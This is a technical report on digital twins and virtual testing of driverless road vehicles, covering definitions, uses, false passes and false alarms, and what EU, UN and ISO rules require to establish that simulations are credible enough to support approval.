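# Digital twins of driverless road vehicles: engineering requirements and safety assurance

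## What a digital twin of a driverless vehicle is and what it is used for

A digital twin of a driverless road vehicle is a virtual model of the vehicle, and usually of the roads and traffic around it, that engineers update with data to match the real thing. Developers use twins to design, train and test driving software, to help decide whether a vehicle may go on public roads, and to look after vehicles already in service. A few projects connect the twin to the vehicle while it drives. The term came from manufacturing and aerospace, and automotive engineers use it more loosely than its originators did.

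### The driving system and how engineers test it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving, without a human driver. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Union's rules for approving such systems, the driving task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognising what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip.

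Every automated driving system (ADS) is designed for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). These conditions include places, times of day, weather, and kinds of road and traffic. The ODD of a shuttle at a port might be limited to one fixed route, speeds below 30 km/h, daylight, and weather without snow.

A scenario is a described traffic situation that engineers can run as a test. For example, another car cuts in from the left at a given moment, gap and speed difference. The European Commission distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical ones (heavy rain, or low sun glaring into a camera) and failure scenarios, in which a component of the vehicle or its automated driving system (ADS) breaks. Engineers can turn one cut-in into thousands of tests by varying the gap and the speeds, far more than anyone can stage on a track. These definitions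 still apply after *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026.

Simulation rarely replaces the whole vehicle at once. In what engineers call in-the-loop testing, they put a real part of the system to work inside a simulated world, and they usually go through four stages:

- Model-in-the-loop: the driving algorithm exists only as a high-level model on an ordinary computer. Engineers use this stage to try ideas quickly.
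- Software-in-the-loop: the actual code, which may be close to its final form, runs on an ordinary computer.
- Hardware-in-the-loop: the final hardware of one subsystem, such as a control unit, runs the final software, with its inputs and outputs connected to the simulation.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a real vehicle drives on a test track or runs on a test bed while simulation supplies some or all of its surroundings.

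At each stage of testing, a real part replaces a modelled one, so fewer models can be wrong. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses real tyres and brakes, so errors in the tyre model no longer affect the result, but errors in the model of a pedestrian stepping out in front still can.

Tests also differ in whether the simulated world reacts to the ADS. In closed-loop testing it does, so if the ADS brakes, the simulated car behind brakes too. In open-loop testing the ADS receives a recording, and the recorded traffic stays the same whatever the ADS does. An open-loop test can show whether the ADS would have detected a cyclist, but it can't reliably show what would have happened next.

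### Digital model, digital shadow and digital twin

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a digital twin. The best-known test is based on which way data flows automatically between the physical object and its digital counterpart. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, used it to sort the manufacturing literature, and Pfeiffer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems*, restate it with examples from cars. A digital model, such as a computer-aided design file of a car, has no automatic data flow in either direction. A digital shadow, such as a dashboard display of speed and mileage, receives data from the vehicle automatically but sends none back. A digital twin also sends data back automatically, so a change in the digital object changes the vehicle.

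A simulation can move from one category to the next. *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025) provides an example. A manufacturer that simulates a car's suspension over a fixed set of road profiles has a digital model. The simulation becomes a digital shadow when sensor readings from a real car stream in and keep it current. It becomes a digital twin when it also predicts how the car will behave and makes decisions for the real suspension. The twin can send back recommendations or corrections instead of control commands, according to *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026).

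A definition based only on data flow does not ensure accuracy, because a simulation with a fast two-way link would meet it even if its tyre model were badly wrong. The UK government's definition, in *Digital Twin (official)* (2025), also requires a twin to be tied to its real-world counterpart "to a known tolerance" and to predict without statistical bias what the counterpart would do. If a car needs 23 metres to stop, a twin that predicts 23 metres, give or take 3, is uncertain but unbiased. A twin that predicts 20 metres, give or take half a metre, is more precise but fails the requirement because it is biased. For complex twins, the government accepts the weaker condition that the range of predictions contains the true value within a stated percentile.

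Several of the government's other conditions are relevant to vehicles. A twin needs a validation envelope, the range of conditions in which it is known to match its physical counterpart. If the real object unexpectedly operates outside that range, someone should reassess the twin immediately. The twin also needs a written set of assumptions. For example, a twin of a car's brakes may leave out the effects of a collision if the assumptions record the omission. Each twin belongs to one known physical object, so every car of a given type would have its own twin, made from a shared template. The physical object must stay safe when the connection to the twin drops.

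The UK government allows a digital twin to run offline. A connected twin takes live data from its physical counterpart, a semi-connected twin mixes real and simulated inputs, and a disconnected twin runs only on simulated inputs but is ready to be reconnected. All three count as digital twins as long as someone records which state they are in.

Much of the automotive work described as digital twins would still not qualify, because it is offline simulation built from real data and is not linked to a particular vehicle. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulation for automated driving, applies the term to virtual replicas of driving environments in general. *DrivIng* (2026), which presents a driving dataset, uses it for an 18 km route rebuilt in the open-source simulator CARLA, with roads and buildings at their true coordinates.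 But the reconstruction works from recorded traffic, which researchers can replay exactly or let react to a new driving system. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes a loop between physical traffic and virtual tests but evaluates it only in simulation. The term is used similarly in neighbouring fields, where *Digital Twins for Intelligent Intersections* (2025), a literature review, found that most studies stop at the simulation stage.

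In this report, "digital twin" covers both connected and offline twins, because approval rules treat them alike. The European Commission defines virtual testing as testing a system with one or more simulation models, and applies its credibility principles to any simulation model or virtual toolchain that supports the validation of an ADS. Neither the definition nor the principles' scope depends on a live data link. A manufacturer therefore has the same obligations whether or not it calls its simulator a twin.

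### Uses, in order of how directly an error could hurt someone

A wrong prediction from a digital twin does more harm the closer the vehicle is to operating on the road. *Twins, pyramids and environments* (Wright, Khatry and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, explains that designers can still adjust a product after a bad prediction, whereas a bad prediction about a finished product results in injury or financial loss.

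Design exploration is therefore one of the safer uses of a twin. In the suspension study, for example, engineers use a twin and deep reinforcement learning (a method in which software improves by trial and reward) to design a suspension and its controller together. If the twin is wrong, the prototype will probably be disappointing, but it still has to go through physical tests.

Digital twins can also supply training data for driving software. Mcity, a test facility for automated vehicles at the University of Michigan, has a complete virtual copy. According to *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), developers can train driving models in the copy and test them at the real site, while data from the site informs the simulation. Errors in training data are harder to trace than design errors because the trained software absorbs them. Humnabadkar and colleagues warn that even subtle differences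 in sensor noise, weather or traffic behaviour can degrade a model when it moves from simulation to the road. Later testing may catch the problem if the tests do not share the fault, but a developer who trains and tests in the same flawed twin may never notice it.

Developers change driving software constantly, and after each change they rerun old tests to check that what used to work still does. This regression testing suits simulation because the same scenario can run again under identical conditions. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless machines and trucks, does software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests on twins of its sites and vehicles. Sell, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at the company, report in *Autonomous Vehicle for Industry 5.0* that this shortens software development, but they don't say by how much. Liu suggests prioritising scenarios for rerunning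 by scoring each one with a weighted sum of time to collision, minimum distance, lane departure, jerkiness and collision risk. The weights determine which failures the developer looks for, so Liu wants them calibrated against traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics.

A digital twin's output first helps bring a vehicle into public use when it informs the decision to release that vehicle. For example, a manufacturer seeking European Union approval for automated valet parking may offer virtual test results as part of its evidence, and the authority has to judge whether they are credible. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows up to 1,500 registrations of a type per year, but the European Commission added technical requirements in 2026 so that valet-parking vehicles could be approved in unlimited numbers. One mistaken approval could then affect every car of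 that type. United Nations rules of June 2026 also require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

Digital twins can be used to monitor and maintain fleets of vehicles already in service. *Engineering Automotive Digital Twins on Standardized Architectures* (Ramdhan, Trandinh and colleagues, 2025) cites a twin of a brake system that predicts when the brakes will need attention. If such a prediction is too optimistic, a car with worn brakes stays in service. Wright and colleagues are less concerned about lifetime prediction because other safety checks are likely to be in place. This reasoning is weaker for an uncrewed vehicle, which has no driver to notice that the brakes feel soft. The technology is also less mature than the term "digital twin" suggests. *A Systematic Mapping Study of Digital Twins for Diagnosis in Transportation* (Prikler and Wotawa, 2024)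 found that few papers describe any diagnostic process, and that most existing approaches only monitor a system or detect that a fault exists.

Live support to a moving vehicle leaves the least room for error. Ramdhan and colleagues built a working example with a one-tenth-scale car. The car turns its laser-scanner readings into a list of nearby objects and sends the list over Wi-Fi to the twin. The twin identifies the vehicle ahead, calculates a safe following speed and sends it back to the car, which converts it into motor commands. An operator can also trigger emergency braking remotely. The design allows at most 100 milliseconds of network delay from car to twin, during which a full-size car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 metres. Because of their hardware, the researchers also accepted clocks that agree only to within 100 milliseconds, and they acknowledge that many standards for safety-critical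 vehicle functions are stricter.

Live twins can also serve several vehicles at once. *A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system in which roadside cameras and lidar (laser scanners) send data to a replica in the cloud, which predicts collisions for connected vehicles. Either arrangement would meet the UK government's condition only if the vehicles stayed safe when the link was down.

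This order is based on how directly an error leads to harm, but errors that lead to harm less directly can cause more of it. A fault in live support may affect one car for a few seconds, while a wrong release decision affects a whole fleet until someone discovers the mistake.

### Uncrewed operation, false passes and false alarms

During a road trial with a safety driver, the driver can take over when the ADS makes a mistake that simulation did not reveal, so the developer can learn about the twin without anyone being hurt. An uncrewed vehicle has no driver to do this. Wright and colleagues argue that because its ADS also lacks the "common sense" that people assume human operators will bring to an unfamiliar situation, testing must be more extensive and must include rare, dangerous events. Many of these events are too dangerous to recreate physically, and waiting for them on the road would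 take an impractical number of test miles. Developers therefore have to rely on evidence from the twin in the situations where they have the least real data to check it against.

Remote staff only partly replace a driver. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote intervention operator may request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop, but may not drive the vehicle. The automated driving system (ADS) carries out the manoeuvre, so it still controls the vehicle even when it has failed to detect a pedestrian.

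A twin can mislead its users in two ways. A false pass is a virtual test that the ADS passes although the real vehicle would fail it, and a false alarm is one that the ADS fails although the real vehicle would pass. In an invented example of a false pass, a car travelling at 50 km/h responds half a second after detecting a pedestrian and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 23 metres to stop. In the twin, the ADS detects the pedestrian at 30 metres and the car stops with 7 metres to spare. On the real road, rain scatters the lidar signal in a way the sensor model omits, so the ADS does not detect the pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

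Now suppose that the sensor model is right, and the real car also detects the pedestrian at 30 metres, but the twin's road surface is too slippery and allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared. The virtual car needs 31 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The real car would have stopped in 23 metres, so the simulated collision is a false alarm.

False alarms take up engineers' time and can lead them to change correct software, perhaps making it brake harder and more often than it should. But engineers have a reason to investigate a failed test and none to investigate a false pass, so with no one on board, the first sign of a false pass may be a collision. Developers can lower that risk by deliberately making the twin pessimistic, with slippery roads and poor sensors, but this produces more false alarms. A twin biased in this way would no longer meet the UK government's definition,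 even if it were the safer tool for a release decision.

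## What approval rules and standards ask of virtual test evidence

An authority that approves driverless vehicles cannot rerun every virtual test in an application, and it cannot tell from the reported results alone whether a pass is false. Approval rules therefore require the manufacturer to provide evidence about the simulation itself along with its results, and they also require tests of the real vehicle. As of December 2026, an engineer is most likely to encounter the European Union's 2022 regulation, which is in force, and two United Nations texts that governments approved in June 2026. None of the three specifies how accurate a simulation must be.

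### The United Nations rules of June 2026

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) covers largely the same material under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members take the requirements into national law by their own procedures. The same provision can have a different number in each text. For example, tests by the authority come under 8.3.3 in the UN regulation and 6.3.3 in the GTR.

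The assessor first examines the manufacturer, which needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls risk. This system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system (ADS) and pass an audit. The manufacturer must then submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, calls the safety case the text's "center of gravity". According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must support its case with simulation, track tests and road trials. After approval, the manufacturer continues to monitor its vehicles and report how they perform.

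Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that the manufacturer also has to establish the credibility of its test methods, including track and road tests. For simulation, the unit of assessment is the toolchain, the connected set of models and software that produces the virtual results. In June 2026 negotiators added a paragraph to the GTR that requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record from a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In the earlier example, the twin's sensor model left out the scattering of lidar in rain. The manufacturer would have to list rain as a limitation, which it can do only if it knows about the omission, and the pedestrian test that the car passed would then count only for dry weather.

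Sidley notes that the authority may go beyond the documents and ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. It may also run its own confirmatory tests, although the GTR leaves each country to decide whether to use them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that would allow some confirmatory tests to be virtual, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. A virtual test in the manufacturer's own toolchain would repeat any error in the models, so it can confirm that the manufacturer reported its results correctly but not that the results are accurate. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors could also name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would help counter selective testing, which a check of the toolchain alone would not reveal.

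UN experts have drafted a guidance and interpretation document that uses examples to explain the regulation's requirements, including those on simulation credibility. It adds no obligations, and governments may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A second phase of negotiation starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its proposals are due by January 2029.

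### When the UN regulation takes effect

UN Regulation No. 185 was still legally a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally sent it to the countries in the 1958 agreement in a depositary notice dated 30 July 2026. Under the notice, the regulation will be adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, about two months before governments may adopt the guidance. A country that objects, or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation yet, will not be bound by it on that date. The notice's timetable differs from the one UN News reported after the June vote, which had the new rules entering into force in roughly one month.

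GTR 26 follows a different process. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the United States' vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that the vote itself establishes a global technical regulation. Each member of the 1998 agreement is then expected to start bringing all or part of the text into its own law, and to explain in writing if it finds that it can't. GTR 26 places no duty on manufacturers in a country until that country has brought it into law.

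### The European Union's credibility framework

Manufacturers who apply for approval in the European Union already work under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. Part 4 of its Annex III deals with the credibility of virtual toolchains. There the European Commission names five properties of a credible simulation:

- Capability: what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it.
- Accuracy: how well it reproduces the data it is meant to reproduce.
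- Correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are.
- Usability: how much training and experience its users need.
- Fitness for purpose: how well it suits the operational design domain (ODD) and the assessment of the ADS.

The Commission lists five factors that contribute to these properties, because an assessor cannot observe the properties directly in a simulator. The manufacturer must document each factor in a "simulation handbook".

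| Factor | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|
| Management of the models | Which version of the toolchain produced which results, and how the company reviewed each release |
| The team's experience and expertise | Why it trusts the people who validate the toolchain and the people who run the tests |
| Analysis and description | The purpose, assumptions and limits of the toolchain, and why the tolerated difference from reality is acceptable |
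| Data pedigree | Where the validation data came from, how good they are, whether they cover the simulated functions, and how engineers calibrated the models |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | Whether the models compute correctly, how closely they match reality, and how far the results could vary |

For each factor, the assessor compares the quality the manufacturer has achieved with the quality the use requires. Part 4 gives no scale for this comparison. It says the manufacturer should examine how critical each model is, so that models with little influence on safety may be exempted from the full assessment.

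The outcome is an envelope within which the virtual tool may support the assessment of the ADS. For the port shuttle described earlier, the envelope might cover only its fixed route in daylight. If the manufacturer later submits simulated night runs, they fall outside the envelope, however realistic they look. A toolchain that is credible for one decision can be unusable for another, so an engineer should be wary of a supplier who offers a "validated simulator" without saying which uses it was validated for.

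Part 4 is most demanding, and least clear, about scenarios nobody has checked. The manufacturer must list its validation scenarios and their parameter limits, and choose enough scenarios that the toolchain will "perform in the same manner" in those outside the validation scope. No finite set of comparisons can guarantee this. If simulated cut-ins match real ones at 20 and 30 km/h, they probably also match at 25 km/h, because tyre forces and sensor geometry change smoothly between those speeds. They may not match when a motorcycle cuts in, because its radar reflection may be quite different from a car's. The assessor therefore has to judge an argument about why the unchecked scenarios resemble the checked ones.

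If simulated traffic behaves randomly, the manufacturer has to state how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. If it buys models from suppliers, it has to explain why it trusts them. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) proposes a process and contents for the handbook of a single sensor model, with similar documents expected for every other part of the toolchain. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has issued technical guidance on credibility assessment as part of its interpretation of the regulation.

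The authority may carry out physical tests of the complete integrated toolchain, but it may not substitute its own judgment of the validation team's expertise for the manufacturer's. The manufacturer demonstrates that expertise by showing how it applies ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, or something similar. An assessor who thinks the team is too inexperienced can still question its processes and results.

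### Why simulation alone is not enough for EU approval

Under Part 3 of the same annex, approval tests may include simulations, manoeuvres on a test track and drives in real traffic, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", however good the toolchain. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, leaving out any that fall outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

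In one required test, the vehicle keeps its lane for at least five minutes while other vehicles swerve ahead of it or drive close beside it. In others, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h, or the vehicle in front brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. The cut-in tests must include situations where a collision is avoidable and situations where it is not. The authority picks the combinations of speed, target and lane curvature, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for one known set.

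The Commission sets no minimum share of physical testing beyond this list. A manufacturer could submit a few dozen track runs and a hundred thousand simulated ones and still comply. For conditions that nobody tested, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control, and virtual evidence matters most there. The required physical tests protect against large errors in the twin, but much less against errors that appear only in rare conditions. For example, they could miss a mistake in how the twin models the lidar in heavy rain unless the authority tests in rain.

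The European Union's general law on type approval, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), also requires mathematical models to be validated against a physical test. This involves proving that the model's results are comparable with the test's and writing a validation report. If a later change to the model or its software is likely to invalidate that report, the approval authority must be told and may require a new validation.

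In its March 2026 amendment, the European Commission replaced a figure on turning distances, changed a paragraph on how manufacturers manage their contractors, and added an annex for automated valet parking. It left the tests in Part 3 and the credibility principles in Part 4 unchanged. Under the valet parking annex, the authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the vehicle, but the manufacturer still sets the accuracy threshold for any simulator used to produce part of the evidence.

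### A standard for the whole test environment, and one for metrics

In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments that developers use to evaluate automated driving systems. It covers open-loop and closed-loop tests. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) sooner than a full international standard and with less consensus.

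According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, qualification has three levels: how the simulation environment performs, how it is developed, and how people use it. The third deserves as much attention as the first two, because an accurate simulator can still produce a false pass if a tester loads an old map or runs a scenario at a speed for which nobody has checked the tyre model.

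The ISO scheme does not cover validation of individual models, such as a lidar or tyre model, or assessment of how well the ADS drives. A manufacturer with a qualified environment therefore still needs separate evidence that each important model is sound and that the vehicle is safe. The qualification can support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

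It makes sense to assess the environment as a whole because errors in separate models can cancel out or add up. A lidar model that detects pedestrians slightly late and a brake model that stops the car slightly early may each look acceptable, and together give the right stopping point only because their errors cancel. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to assessing credibility and finds that all of them were designed for standalone models. Extending them to a set of connected models is an unsolved problem, partly because test data for the complete set often do not exist, or because suppliers and carmakers cannot share them. The EU framework mentions validation of the integrated system only as one of several options, so a manufacturer could argue that validating the parts is enough.

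ISO/PAS 34506 grew out of research for Transport Canada, the national transport department. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues based their method on the operational design domain (ODD) and the objective of each test, and checked it with physical tests on a Canadian track. They then planned a pilot study to find out whether other organisations could reproduce it. The published scheme is only two months old and has not yet built a record in real approvals. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driving-software developer that contributed to the document, told Highways News that the company hopes it will be extended to "the latest advances in simulation methods".

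A scheme for qualifying an environment still needs metrics. ASAM, an industry association that develops standards for simulation and test data, says no standardised metrics exist for the quality of simulation models and frameworks, particularly for sensor simulation. Models of vehicle dynamics are a rare exception. One developer might judge a lidar model by the number of points it returns from a pedestrian, and another by the distance at which the driving software first reports a pedestrian. Both could report 95% accuracy, but those figures would not show which model was better.

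ASAM's project on quantifying simulation quality (QSQ) aims to fix this. It began in December 2025, and its participants include BMW, Mercedes-Benz and the UK's National Physical Laboratory. ASAM plans to release the standard in July 2027. It should contain an agreed set of metrics, weights that depend on the use, and a machine-readable format for exchanging results. ASAM will not rank tools or set pass marks, although it suggests that authorities could use the format to set minimum criteria.

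### The dispute over fixed thresholds

For now, the manufacturer sets most of the numerical criteria. Under the EU framework, it chooses the measures for comparing the simulation with reality, sets the required correlation in its own analysis, and justifies the tolerance for the test's objective. It then estimates the uncertainty in the results and adds safety margins to match. The UN texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, as Japan's representative explained at a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

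The same gap exists in work on virtual testing for vehicle regulations more generally. After a workshop in May 2026, experts listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a white paper from the industry association prostep ivip, proposes a qualitative credibility level to help managers and simulation engineers understand each other, but it doesn't set a numerical limit either.

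The error a manufacturer chooses to tolerate determines whether it accepts a twin. Suppose a real car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and its twin predicts 20 metres, an error of 13%. A manufacturer that tolerates errors of up to 5% would reject the twin, but one that tolerates up to 15% would accept it. If the second manufacturer then simulated a pedestrian who is 22 metres away when the car detects them, the virtual car would stop with 2 metres to spare, but the real car would hit the pedestrian.

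The second manufacturer could have avoided the false pass without a better twin. Under its tolerance, a predicted stopping distance of 20 metres could mean a real distance of up to 20 ÷ 0.85, or about 23.5 metres. That is more than 22 metres, so the manufacturer should have counted the test as a failure. A loose tolerance can be safe if the margin is wide enough to cover it, so an assessor should ask for the tolerance and the margin together.

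One argument for leaving these numbers to the manufacturer is that the vehicles differ so much. An error of 1 metre in stopping distance matters little for a shuttle crossing an empty yard at walking pace, but it matters a great deal for a car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h. A single limit would be too strict for the shuttle or too lax for the car. The Commission concludes that the framework has to be general and informed by risk because driving systems and types of simulation vary so widely. A fixed number could also become obsolete as simulation methods change, and revising an international regulation takes years.

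The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and automated-vehicle developers in the United States, makes a similar argument about the draft GTR. It wants validation requirements to depend on risk and allow for different operating conditions. The draft required manufacturers to document the credentials of individual employees, but the Alliance wants assessors to look at the reliability of simulation outputs instead.

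However, the applicant sets the criteria that it then has to meet. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls the existing approaches "largely declarative" because they depend on what the model's developer reports about its own work and offer few ways to check it independently. This weakness is worse when a supplier delivers a closed model and the carmaker passes on the supplier's assurances. If every manufacturer uses its own measures and limits, an authority can't compare two applications or use one to judge what limit would be reasonable for the next.

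The lack of a threshold can also hurt manufacturers. The Alliance complains that the draft GTR gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers cannot tell when they have tested enough, and that authorities in different countries may judge the same simulation evidence differently. Some divergence is already likely, because China's representative told the UN working party that its national regulation adds more detailed provisions to the GTR draft. The Alliance also says that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review, but if it is right, authorities will have trouble challenging a manufacturer's numbers even where the rules allow it.

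The argument for flexibility is strongest for sensor models, because a regulator can't set a sensible limit before anyone has agreed what to measure. It is weaker for braking and steering, because documented quality criteria for vehicle dynamics already exist. Authorities could require a minimum accuracy for a stated use without waiting for ASAM. The manufacturer would still have to justify its own limits for perception, where false passes such as the one in rain are hardest to find.

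### Countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles

In the United States and Canada, no authority approves vehicle types before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the national safety standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. American law requires those standards to be objective, which makes it hard to include a requirement that simulation be shown to be "credible". The Alliance suggests putting the safety case into a separate regulation on documentation, which NHTSA could enforce through reviews and audits without having to approve vehicles before sale.

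NHTSA has so far chosen voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a comment period in July 2026, running until July 2027, on an update that may include a chapter on verification and validation with advanced testing methods. An American developer that sells only at home therefore doesn't have to submit its simulation handbook to a federal assessor. If it also wants to sell in Europe, it needs to keep its validation data and model versions from the start, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

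## Deciding what the twin is for and setting its requirements

Approval rules leave the manufacturer to choose most of the numbers. The choice should start from the decision the twin will support. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle et al., 2022) points out that the quality a simulation needs depends on the purpose of its data, and that engineers must know what they are testing, and against which requirements, before they can choose metrics. A twin's intended use is the decision its output will support, together with the conditions in which it may be used for that decision.

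An engineer can set the requirements in four steps:

1. Name the decision. "Simulating pedestrian crossings" is only an activity. "Deciding whether a software release may drive uncrewed past the crossings on one route, in dry daylight" is a decision, and it can turn out to be wrong.
2. State how a wrong answer could cause harm. A false pass here would release a car that cannot always stop for a pedestrian. A false alarm might lead engineers to make the car brake too readily, so that other cars run into the back of it.
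3. Judge how much the decision depends on the twin, by asking what other evidence would reveal the mistake before the car entered service.
4. Derive requirements for accuracy, coverage, timing and record-keeping. They should be stricter where the harm is worse and where there is less other evidence.

For the third step, the Joint Research Centre's guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), adapts a four-level scale from helicopter certification. At the lowest level, developers use simulation to learn about the system, and it receives no credit towards approval. At the second, simulation helps them choose which critical cases to test physically. At the third, it receives credit for part of the test domain, with physical tests to supplement it. At the fourth, it replaces physical tests. Since EU approval always requires some physical tests, simulation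 can replace only those outside the compulsory set.

Even a twin used only to choose track tests can do harm. If its lidar model leaves out the effect of rain, wet crossings will look easy in simulation, and the team may never test the car on a wet track.

### The EU criticality assessment

Under the EU rule, which is in force, a manufacturer must examine how far each model and tool in its toolchain could be responsible for a safety error in the finished vehicle. The European Commission names two things to consider. One is the severity of the consequences for people, for which it suggests the severity classes of ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software. The other is the degree to which the simulated results influence the automated driving system (ADS). The assessment has three possible outcomes:

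- The model or tool clearly needs the full credibility assessment.
- The assessor decides whether it needs the full assessment.
- It does not need the assessment.

The Commission does not say which combinations of severity and influence lead to which outcome. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest a matrix from NASA, the American space agency, in which red, yellow and green cells correspond to the three outcomes. Its scale of consequences runs from negligible to catastrophic, which means permanent disability or death. Its scale of influence depends on what other evidence the decision-maker has:

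| Influence of the simulation | Other evidence available |
|---|---|
| Controlling | None from the real vehicle, a similar vehicle or another simulation |
| Significant | None from the real vehicle, but either ample tests of a similar one or credible results from another simulation |
| Moderate | Limited tests of the real vehicle and ample tests of a similar one; or no tests of the real vehicle, but both ample tests of a similar one and credible results from another simulation |
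| Minor | Some tests of the real vehicle |
| Negligible | Ample tests of the real vehicle; or some tests and credible results from another simulation |

Two models in the same twin, such as the brake and lidar models, can get very different ratings even though an error in either could lead to a pedestrian's death. If the manufacturer has hundreds of braking runs on dry asphalt, the brake model has little influence on conclusions about dry braking. But the lidar model's influence on conclusions about lidar performance in heavy rain is controlling if nobody has tested the lidar in those conditions, which makes the model a clear candidate for the full assessment.

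NASA's scale measures influence on a decision, whereas the Commission refers to influence on the ADS. A careful manufacturer would consider both, because they can differ. For example, if a developer trained the driving software in a twin and then gathered all its approval evidence on a track, the twin would strongly influence the software but have little influence on the approval decision.

The scale also gives credit for a second simulation, even though two simulators can share a fault. If neither models how rain scatters lidar light, their agreement is not evidence that either is accurate in rain. An assessor should check whether the second simulation uses different models and data before letting it lower the rating.

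Rating each model separately is also risky, because a manufacturer may find that none matters much even though their errors can add up. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* recommends asking how much each model's error affects the output that the decision depends on, in the scenarios relevant to that decision.

Criticality should then determine how much evidence each model needs. The same paper describes a questionnaire from IRT SystemX, a French research institute, that scores a model on sensitivity, uncertainty, verification, validation and use. The minimum score for each depends partly on how critical the simulation is and on whether the model will become part of a larger set. According to Siemens, whose Dutch software subsidiary took part, the Dutch vehicle authority and the Joint Research Centre began working with the EU framework in October 2022 and applied every step of it to automated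 valet parking.

### ISO 26262 tool qualification

The Commission derived its criticality assessment from ISO 26262, which requires developers to consider whether they can rely on their software tools. Under the standard, they ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. This is the tool impact (TI). They then ask how likely someone is to prevent or notice the fault, which is the tool error detection (TD). Together, the answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

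| | Fault very likely to be noticed (TD1) | Fault fairly likely to be noticed (TD2) | All other cases (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool cannot introduce or miss an error (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Tool can introduce or miss an error (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The level indicates how much confidence the tool needs, not how much has been established. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but one at TCL2 or TCL3 does, using methods that depend on how safety-critical the product software is. Developers can point to the tool's record in use, evaluate how its supplier developed it, validate it with tests, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a project that judged tool impact separately for each use and qualified an existing tool with a set of tests.

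A twin that helps to release a car can miss an error, so it falls in the second row. If the team repeats every important virtual test on a track, it will probably notice a fault in the twin, and the result is TCL1. If the team puts most virtual passes straight into the safety case, the result is TCL3. A team can therefore reduce its dependence on a twin by adding physical checks. Unlike the EU assessment, the table does not include how badly someone could be hurt. The developer considers severity only afterwards, when choosing the qualification methods.

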